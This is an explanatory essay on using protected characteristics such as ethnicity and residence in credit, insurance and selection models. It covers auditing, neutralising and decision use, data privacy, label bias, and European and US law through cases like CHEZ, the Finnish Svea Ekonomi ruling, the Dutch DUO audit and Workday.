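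In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues made a well-known case for using race to predict how college applicants will perform. They argued that a college that values fairness should make these predictions the same way as one that doesn't, but use them differently, for instance by setting different thresholds. In their empirical example of college admissions, including race could improve both fairness and the performance of the admitted class.

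An invented example shows how both can improve. Suppose a college has decided to admit 40 of 80 applicants from group B. Forty have high grades and modest test scores, and 80 per cent of them would graduate. The other 40 have high test scores and modest grades, and 60 per cent would graduate. In the much larger group A, test scores predict graduation better than grades do, so a model without access to group membership gives test scores more weight for everyone. It picks the second 40, of whom 24 would graduate. A model that includes group membership picks the first 40, of whom 32 would graduate, and no applicant from group A loses a place.

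The argument is strong where the college can measure the outcome fairly and has enough data on each group. It does not show that race should affect the prediction if graduation itself reflects unequal treatment at the college. Unlike auditing and neutralising, including race also requires the college to treat two applicants with the same record differently because of their race, which is direct discrimination if it leaves one of them worse off.

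### Prices that no longer match costs

A score is *calibrated* if it matches what happens on average, so that 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 repay. Ghili and colleagues concede that no method aimed at proxies, including their own, produces calibrated scores. In the two-area example, customers in the first area cost 108 on average but pay 120, while those in the second cost 152 and pay 140.

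A competitor with blind prices could charge 110 in the first area, win those customers and still make a profit. The first insurer would keep only customers from the second area and lose 12 on each. Lindholm and colleagues mention this danger, which economists call adverse selection. It is much smaller if every insurer has to follow the same rule.

The next table compares four ways of pricing the same customers. The typical error is the root mean square difference between a customer's price and the average cost for that customer's area and group.

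| Prices based on | Prices | Extra paid by group 2 on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and own group | 100, 120, 140, 160 | 52 | 0 |
| Area alone | 108, 152 | 26.4 | 16 |
| Area, with group neutralised | 120, 140 | 12 | 20 |
| Neither | 130 | 0 | 27 |

Each step down the table treats the groups more equally and matches individual costs less well. Hansen and colleagues prove general versions of this trade-off. An insurer can merge price classes until their ethnic make-up is similar, or move money between classes to help one group, but beyond a certain point both methods move prices further from individual risks. Hansen and colleagues also show that two classifications with equally strong links to a protected group can differ greatly in the cost of reaching the same target for that group.

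Losing calibration is a real drawback, but the blind price is not a neutral benchmark. It is correct for each area as a whole, yet members of group 1 in the second area pay 152 when they cost 120. For a bank, a neutralised score is no longer a probability of repayment, so a threshold of 0.8 will not mark the break-even point and the bank has to check its expected losses separately.

### Collecting the data

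Including protected characteristics explicitly requires data that many people would rather not give. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe three ways to collect them. People can state their own group, which is usually the most accurate method but leaves many records missing. Paid staff can assign groups from photographs or text, which is expensive and less accurate. A model can also infer the group from other data, which is cheap and common but the most prone to error.

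Even a few errors in recording group membership weaken the correction. Suppose the insurer in the two-area example records the wrong group for a random 5 per cent of customers. Some members of group 1 then count towards group 2's average cost and vice versa, so the estimated group difference shrinks and the area difference grows. The neutralised prices are about 117 and 143, a gap of 26 instead of 20. If 20 per cent of the records are wrong, the prices are 111 and 149 and about three-quarters of the distortion remains, so a company could announce that it had controlled for ethnicity when it had mostly not done so.

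Errors in inferred ethnicity are unlikely to be random, especially when lenders infer it partly from applicants' addresses. Andrus and Villeneuve add that the most common method of this kind uses only six census categories, so it cannot reveal unequal treatment within a broad category such as Asian American and Pacific Islander.

The race a person reports on a form can also differ from the race strangers assume. If loan officers discriminated based on appearance, data on self-reported race would miss part of the effect.

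Privacy is at risk even when data does not leak. Andrus and Villeneuve describe PATTERN, a tool the US government developed in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it for a different purpose, choosing which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Government agencies also increasingly ask companies for their data, and a list of customers' origins could help an agency find people to deport. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it.

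These are strong reasons to limit collection, but refusing to collect data also harms people. Many US states and localities left race out of their early Covid-19 records, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all collection, but they want organisations to state the purpose and the recipients, report back on what the data achieved, and ask people again whether they consent.

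Privatising the protected characteristic can help protect customers' privacy. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the pricing method for insurers that have only the privatised data. In randomised response, a simple form of privatisation, a customer's device reports the wrong group with a known probability, say 20 per cent. No single report is then reliable, but the insurer can use the known error rate to remove the errors' average effect from its estimates. It cannot do this if the error rate is unknown, and the corrected estimates need data from more customers to be as precise as estimates from accurate reports.

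### Segregated districts

Neutralising requires the model to separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of residence, which is harder in more segregated cities. When two features are nearly identical, as income and residence were in the bank's earlier model, the model's weights can be very unstable.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 customers in each area, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 100 within each group. The blind price for an area then has a standard error of about 3. With the 80 to 20 split in the example, the neutralised price has a slightly larger standard error of about 4. If the split were 99 to 1, the insurer would have to estimate the cost of the smaller group in each area from ten people. The standard error would rise to 16 for each price and 22 for the difference between the two prices, which is more than the true difference of 20.

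With 100,000 customers in each area, the standard error of each price would fall to 1.6. But if the areas were completely segregated, no amount of data could separate the two effects. Lindholm and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of a degree from a girls' college, since no data exist on men who hold one. The insurer must either assume that the missing group would follow the same pattern as elsewhere, which it cannot check, or drop the feature.

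Penalising large weights would make the estimates more stable but could leave part of the effect of ethnicity in the price. The penalty makes a model share an effect between correlated features, so some of ethnicity's effect would move to residence, and neutralising ethnicity would not remove it.

### When an extra feature copies a faulty label

Everything so far assumes that the recorded costs or decisions are correct. If they are not, the result depends on whether the error is tied to the person or to where they live.

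In the earlier example, loan officers wrongly refused a fifth of the qualified applicants in group B. The blind model with postcodes gave lower scores to equally qualified people in group B's districts. If ethnicity is in the training data and the bank neutralises it, equally qualified people get the same score wherever they live. Including ethnicity helps here even though the labels are biased, because the officers' penalty depended on ethnicity and the model could isolate it.

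Suppose police catch half of all offences in a heavily patrolled district and a quarter elsewhere. One person from each area has two arrests, so the person in the patrolled district has probably committed about four offences and the other about eight. If people in both areas average four offences, and each person's behaviour moves halfway back to that average, the first person will commit four more offences and the second six. The first can then expect 2 more arrests and the second 1.5. A model trained on arrests with residence included will therefore rank the first person as the greater risk, even though the second will commit more offences.

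*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives a rule for when to leave a feature out. Omitting a feature generally improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in all other features, it is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, adding features generally helps.

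However, the true outcome is often unknown. The same study used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county to compare models with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. It had to simulate the actual offences, and which model was better depended on the assumed effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. A developer who includes residence in such a model is therefore making an assumption about crime that cannot be tested with arrest records.

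Health data provide a firmer case, because researchers can compare costs with illness. The study revisited a problem that Obermeyer's team had documented, in which a program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) reports that the researchers trained one model with 128 predictors and another with 150. The smaller model found more high-need patients for extra care and enrolled more Black patients. The researchers attribute this to the model giving more priority to immediate medical need and less to future costs.

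This is good evidence against adding every available feature. It is weaker evidence against including a protected characteristic to neutralise its effect, because the comparison was between a larger and a smaller set of predictors for a faulty label. Using a better label is still the most direct remedy.

### Choosing a use

Auditing is the most widely applicable use of protected characteristics, because models that exclude them need auditing too. A bank can limit the risk of collecting this data by asking only a sample of volunteers for their ethnicity and giving the file to an independent auditor, although volunteers may not be typical of all applicants.

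Neutralising is worth trying when residence has an effect of its own and most districts contain people from each group. It also requires accurate records of ethnicity and labels free of errors tied to place. The bank can check the overlap by counting people from each group in each district, and can check whether the residence effect is stable by refitting the model on resampled data. If the effect changes sign between samples, neutralised scores are no safer than blind ones.

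Using ethnicity in the decision itself needs a stronger reason, such as solid evidence that a feature predicts differently for different groups. Even with that evidence, the bank should first look for facts that explain the difference. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that car insurers barred from using sex could record how people drive, though this raises privacy concerns. Similarly, a home insurer could replace the postcode with each building's flood risk, and a bank could record rent payments for applicants with short credit histories.

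## What the law says about residence and protected data in models

A bank that trains a model on residence and ethnicity must comply with discrimination law, which limits the grounds on which it may decide, and data protection law, which limits the facts it may collect. The rules differ depending on whether the bank uses ethnicity to audit the model, to remove its influence, or to make decisions.

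### Residence as a protected characteristic in France

French law treats residence as a protected characteristic in its own right. The labour and penal codes, as amended in February 2014 and reproduced by the French employment law site LégiSocial, list place of residence alongside ethnicity, surname and physical appearance. A job applicant rejected because of their address therefore doesn't have to show that the district is a proxy for ethnicity.

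The Economic and Social Council, an advisory body, first proposed the ban in 2008, in an opinion on jobs for young people from working-class neighbourhoods. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was based on this proposal and was also meant to protect policies that favour residents of disadvantaged districts. According to a text of the Sénat, the upper house, the national rights ombudsman asked in October 2013 for two new prohibited grounds of discrimination, residence and poverty. Parliament added residence four months later, and the penal code now also covers people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation. French law therefore prohibits discrimination based on an applicant's address and, to some extent, on the social class it may reveal.

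*Tous discriminés ?*, a French legal article, explains that Article 225-1 of the penal code lists the protected characteristics, Article 225-2 names the activities in which distinctions based on them are illegal, and Article 225-3 sets out the justifications. Some uses of a listed characteristic are therefore lawful. Even so, a French bank that uses postcode in its lending model takes a greater legal risk than a bank in a country where residence matters only as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

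### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The EU's directive on race and ethnic origin does not list residence, so a claim about where someone lives depends on the link between the district and an ethnic group. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000 CHEZ, an electricity company, put all the meters in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while in other districts it installed them at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, couldn't read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her. CHEZ said it had placed the meters that high to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

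Nikolova is not Roma, but the court held that the directive protected her because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The same reasoning would help members of group A whom a blind model rejects because they live in group B's districts.

The court then explained that such a practice is direct discrimination if the company introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The Bulgarian court could take several facts as evidence of such reasons. CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the damage and illegal connections. It offered no evidence of the tampering, which it called "common knowledge", and it treated every resident as a suspect for years. If facts like these create a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that ethnicity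 played no part.

If the company's reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, because it affected a far larger share of Roma than of other people. The disadvantage does not have to be especially serious. CHEZ could then defend itself only by showing that the practice was justified. The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting people from electrocution are legitimate aims, but CHEZ would also have to prove three things:

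- The tampering had really happened, and there was still a major risk of it in that district.
- No less restrictive measure would solve the problem.
- The harm to residents was not out of proportion to the benefit.

The Bulgarian equality commission told the court that other suppliers had moved their meters back to a normal height. One of them was EVN, and in a mainly Roma district where it did so, residents pay 95 per cent of charges, according to the blog EU Law Analysis (2015). That figure comes from an article by Nikolova's lawyer and concerns a different town, but such evidence makes it hard to call the pylons necessary. The court thought the practice looked disproportionate but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which supported the claim, now lists the case as closed on its page *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*.

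People wrote the rule in CHEZ, whereas a bank may not know why its model marks down a district. A formula has no reasons, so a court would have to look for the bank's. The judgment covers reasons for keeping a practice as well as for introducing it, and this may matter for models. If an audit shows that the model's residence weight mostly reflects ethnicity, and the bank keeps the weight anyway, a claim of direct discrimination becomes easier to argue. This argument extends the court's reasoning to a situation the court did not consider.

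### A Finnish credit score without a credit history

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the man had no recorded payment defaults, so the lender's system scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and nobody asked about his income. The system gave each group points according to how common poor credit records were in that group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

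The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal noted that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes this as a finding of direct multiple discrimination and adds that the company had six months to change its policy or pay €100,000. The company said it would appeal but did not, so the decision is final.

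The score may well have been statistically accurate. According to Equinet, the company defended it on economic grounds, and men in Finland do default more often than women. The tribunal objected that the lender had judged the man by the average behaviour of people like him and ignored his own finances, so a more accurate model of the same kind would have been just as unlawful.

The tribunal treated the four characteristics differently. The Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA (2020) summarised the decision in a notice to banks: using sex is forbidden without exception, using native language is particularly reprehensible, and using age may be acceptable mainly for young people. The regulator's list of grounds from the Non-Discrimination Act does not include residence, but it ends with "other personal characteristics", which presumably covers it.

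AlgorithmWatch reports that the tribunal thought nobody's ability to repay could be deduced from their place of residence, even by statistical methods. This is doubtful as a general claim about statistics, because repayment rates can differ between districts. But the ruling doesn't depend on that claim, since a district's average is still weak evidence of one resident's ability to repay when the lender never checked that person's income.

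The decision still allows statistical scoring. FIN-FSA explains that banks may use it to supplement verified information about a customer's income and finances. Banks remain responsible for the result even if they buy the score from another company.

### Distance from the parental home

The Dutch agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and it used to choose some of them for home visits to check where they lived. According to a DUO document, a program gave each student risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, and sorted the students into six risk categories. Staff then worked through the list and decided whom to investigate.

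People wrote these rules, so the case does not involve machine learning. The distance rule has an understandable rationale, since a student registered two streets from their parents' home may still live there. But students with a non-European migration background more often live near their parents, and they more often take the basic vocational courses that also earned extra points.

DUO did not record students' migration background, so it could not detect the effect from its own files. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the national statistics office supplied totals by origin for more than 300,000 students, leaving out small groups so that nobody could identify individuals. The table compares students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin, mainly using data from 2014.

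| Event | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| The program rated the student a high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The program created a bias, but most of the problem came from the staff's selection, which an audit of the program alone would have missed. Among students whom the program rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and notes that the working instructions could have caused the difference, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

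Algorithm Audit also could not tell whether one group misused the grant more often than another. The agency had found more misuse among students with a non-European background partly because it had checked them more, and its random sample was too small to settle the question.

DUO's legal problem was that it had no evidence for its criteria. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that they rested on "experience and common sense", according to DataGuidance. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that the agency never evaluated how well the program worked. The education minister accepted that the program indirectly discriminated. Random visits could have shown whether misuse was more common among students living near their parents. If it was, DUO would have had an argument for the distance rule, but it would still have had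 to show that no fairer method was available.

The Dutch government expected courts to disregard evidence from the home visits because the selection was discriminatory, and one court had already done so. In a letter to parliament, the government announced that it would reverse all fines and repayment demands resulting from this selection between 2012 and June 2023, for an expected 10,000 students. Nearly 25,000 had been selected for visits, according to a later government letter. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that students will receive damages of up to €2,000 each, from a budget of €80 million.

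DUO now chooses students for home visits at random, according to DUO's *Student finance and the student travel product*. In June 2026 a state commission advised the whole government to choose people at random or check everybody, and to stop selecting people by postcode, education or income. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that DUO is nevertheless developing a new system to detect misuse, and that the minister has promised an independent check before DUO uses it. Random checks are fair and easy to explain, but they find fewer offenders per visit than targeted checks if the selection criteria predict misuse. Random selection also wouldn't help a bank decide who should get a loan.

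### Processing ethnicity to find bias in the European Union

The Dutch audit worked because a statistics office already held the data. A European bank has no such file, and EU data protection law forbids it from processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which would cover a survey of volunteers. Sex, age and postcode are ordinary personal data, so the bank can check its model for bias against women much more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

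The AI Act of 2024 added another. Article 10(5) permits the developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who has access.
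- No other party receives or sees them.
- The developer deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why it needed them.

Two of these conditions hinder good auditing. A bank that relies on this permission could not give the file to an independent auditor, because the auditor would be another party. Deleting the data after a correction also makes it harder to check the next version of the model.

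The original permission also left out organisations that only use a system, such as a bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, revised the permission. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for that law would have extended the permission to users and to AI systems outside the high-risk category. A company that plans delivery areas or sets online prices could benefit from such an extension, since those uses are not on the high-risk list.

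Permission to process data does not oblige customers to supply them, nor does it allow a company to discriminate. For example, a bank that has lawfully collected customers' ethnicity to correct its model still may not refuse somebody because of it.

### Two opposite risks in the United States

An American bank can face a discrimination claim whether it uses ethnicity or ignores it. Suppose that, to narrow its approval gap, the bank approves group A at a score of 0.80 and group B at 0.75. An applicant from group A who scores 0.77 loses the loan because of ethnicity and can claim direct discrimination. If the bank instead ignores ethnicity and applies 0.80 to everybody, it may exclude many more people in group B. They may then have a claim of indirect discrimination where the law recognises one, unless the bank can justify the rule and no model that discriminates less would work equally well.

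In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court addressed the conflict between avoiding indirect discrimination and avoiding direct discrimination. The city of New Haven had held promotion exams for firefighters, and white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a claim of indirect discrimination. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and the court held that discarding the results because of race was itself direct discrimination. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for indirect discrimination. The court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to every group while they are still designing it.

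In 1991 Congress ruled out one remedy by forbidding employers to adjust employment test scores, or set different cut-offs, by race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The proposal by Kleinberg and Ludwig's team for college admissions would therefore be very hard to defend today.

Auditing carries much less risk. *Credit discrimination is illegal*, a page by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explains that lenders may sometimes ask about race, sex and other protected characteristics, mainly to help show that they follow the law. They may not reject anyone because of the answers. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask, but most other lenders are not allowed to.

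### The federal retreat and the states' reply

Since 2025 the federal government has tried to remove the risk of liability for indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it. In November the CFPB proposed removing the concept from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its regulations that applied it to organisations receiving federal money.

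These measures differ in legal force. Congress wrote a ban on indirect discrimination into employment law in 1991, so a president cannot abolish it by executive order, and workers can still sue. In credit, the ban depends more on an agency's reading of the statute, which a later administration can change. Lenders are therefore more exposed than employers to shifts in federal policy, whether those tighten or loosen the rules.

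In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, replied with the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that indirect discrimination remains unlawful under federal and state civil rights laws, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite a statute. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair.

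The guidance creates no new rights or duties. It is also not a neutral account of the law, because its signatories openly oppose the administration. But these officials can bring their own cases, so a national lender that stopped measuring its approval gap because federal agencies had lost interest would take a considerable risk in those 14 states.

### The Workday case

A lawsuit filed in 2023 against Workday, a California company whose software screens job applicants for other employers, tests how these rules apply to AI. The plaintiffs want to represent a large class of applicants and allege discrimination against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected most of the company's latest attempt to narrow the case.

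Lin held that Workday could be liable under California law to people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. A strict state law could therefore apply to a developer based in that state even when the people affected live elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. This resembles the bank analyst's rule about gaps in address histories, except that the gaps here can result from illness rather than immigration.

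Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That is a reasonable answer to a claim that the software used race directly, but not to the claim about proxies, since a model that isn't given protected traits can still use employment gaps. The company also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and those tests could be stronger evidence. So far the judge has decided only that the claims may proceed, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

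### Which uses each system permits

The table applies these rules to the three uses of protected data. The entries on neutralising are inferences, because none of the cases above involved a model that used ethnicity in training and then removed its effect.

| System | Auditing | Neutralising | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, under strict conditions for ethnicity | Probably, where it is necessary to correct bias | Ethnicity: no, with narrow exceptions |
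| France | Residence: yes. Ethnicity: very limited | Residence: probably. Ethnicity: hard for lack of data | Both generally barred, but policies may help poor districts |
| Finland | Yes, within EU limits | Probably, if the characteristic no longer affects the score | Sex: never. Age: mainly for the young |
| Netherlands | Yes, as with the statistics office's group totals | Untested | Ethnicity: no. Distance: only with objective justification |
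| United States | Yes, and generally required for mortgages | Uncertain | Race: generally no |

France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. A French bank can easily compare how it treats different districts, but it will struggle to find out whether the differences follow ethnicity. French law partly makes up for this by listing residence as a protected characteristic, so a claimant can rely on the address alone.

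The exceptions in EU law are also narrow. The Court of Justice of the European Union mentions two in the CHEZ judgment, one for jobs that genuinely require a certain origin and one for measures member states take to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity. A private bank that lowers its threshold for one ethnic group on its own initiative fits neither exception well.

A bank that neutralises ethnicity has a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination, because two applicants who differ only in ethnicity receive the same score. An American plaintiff could still object that the bank chose its formula with race in mind, and that another formula would have approved the loan. The bank's position is stronger if it neutralises ethnicity while building the model, before any applicant has a score, since New Haven's mistake in *Ricci* was to discard results that people had already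 earned. But *Ricci* concerned employment, and a court might not apply the same reasoning to credit.
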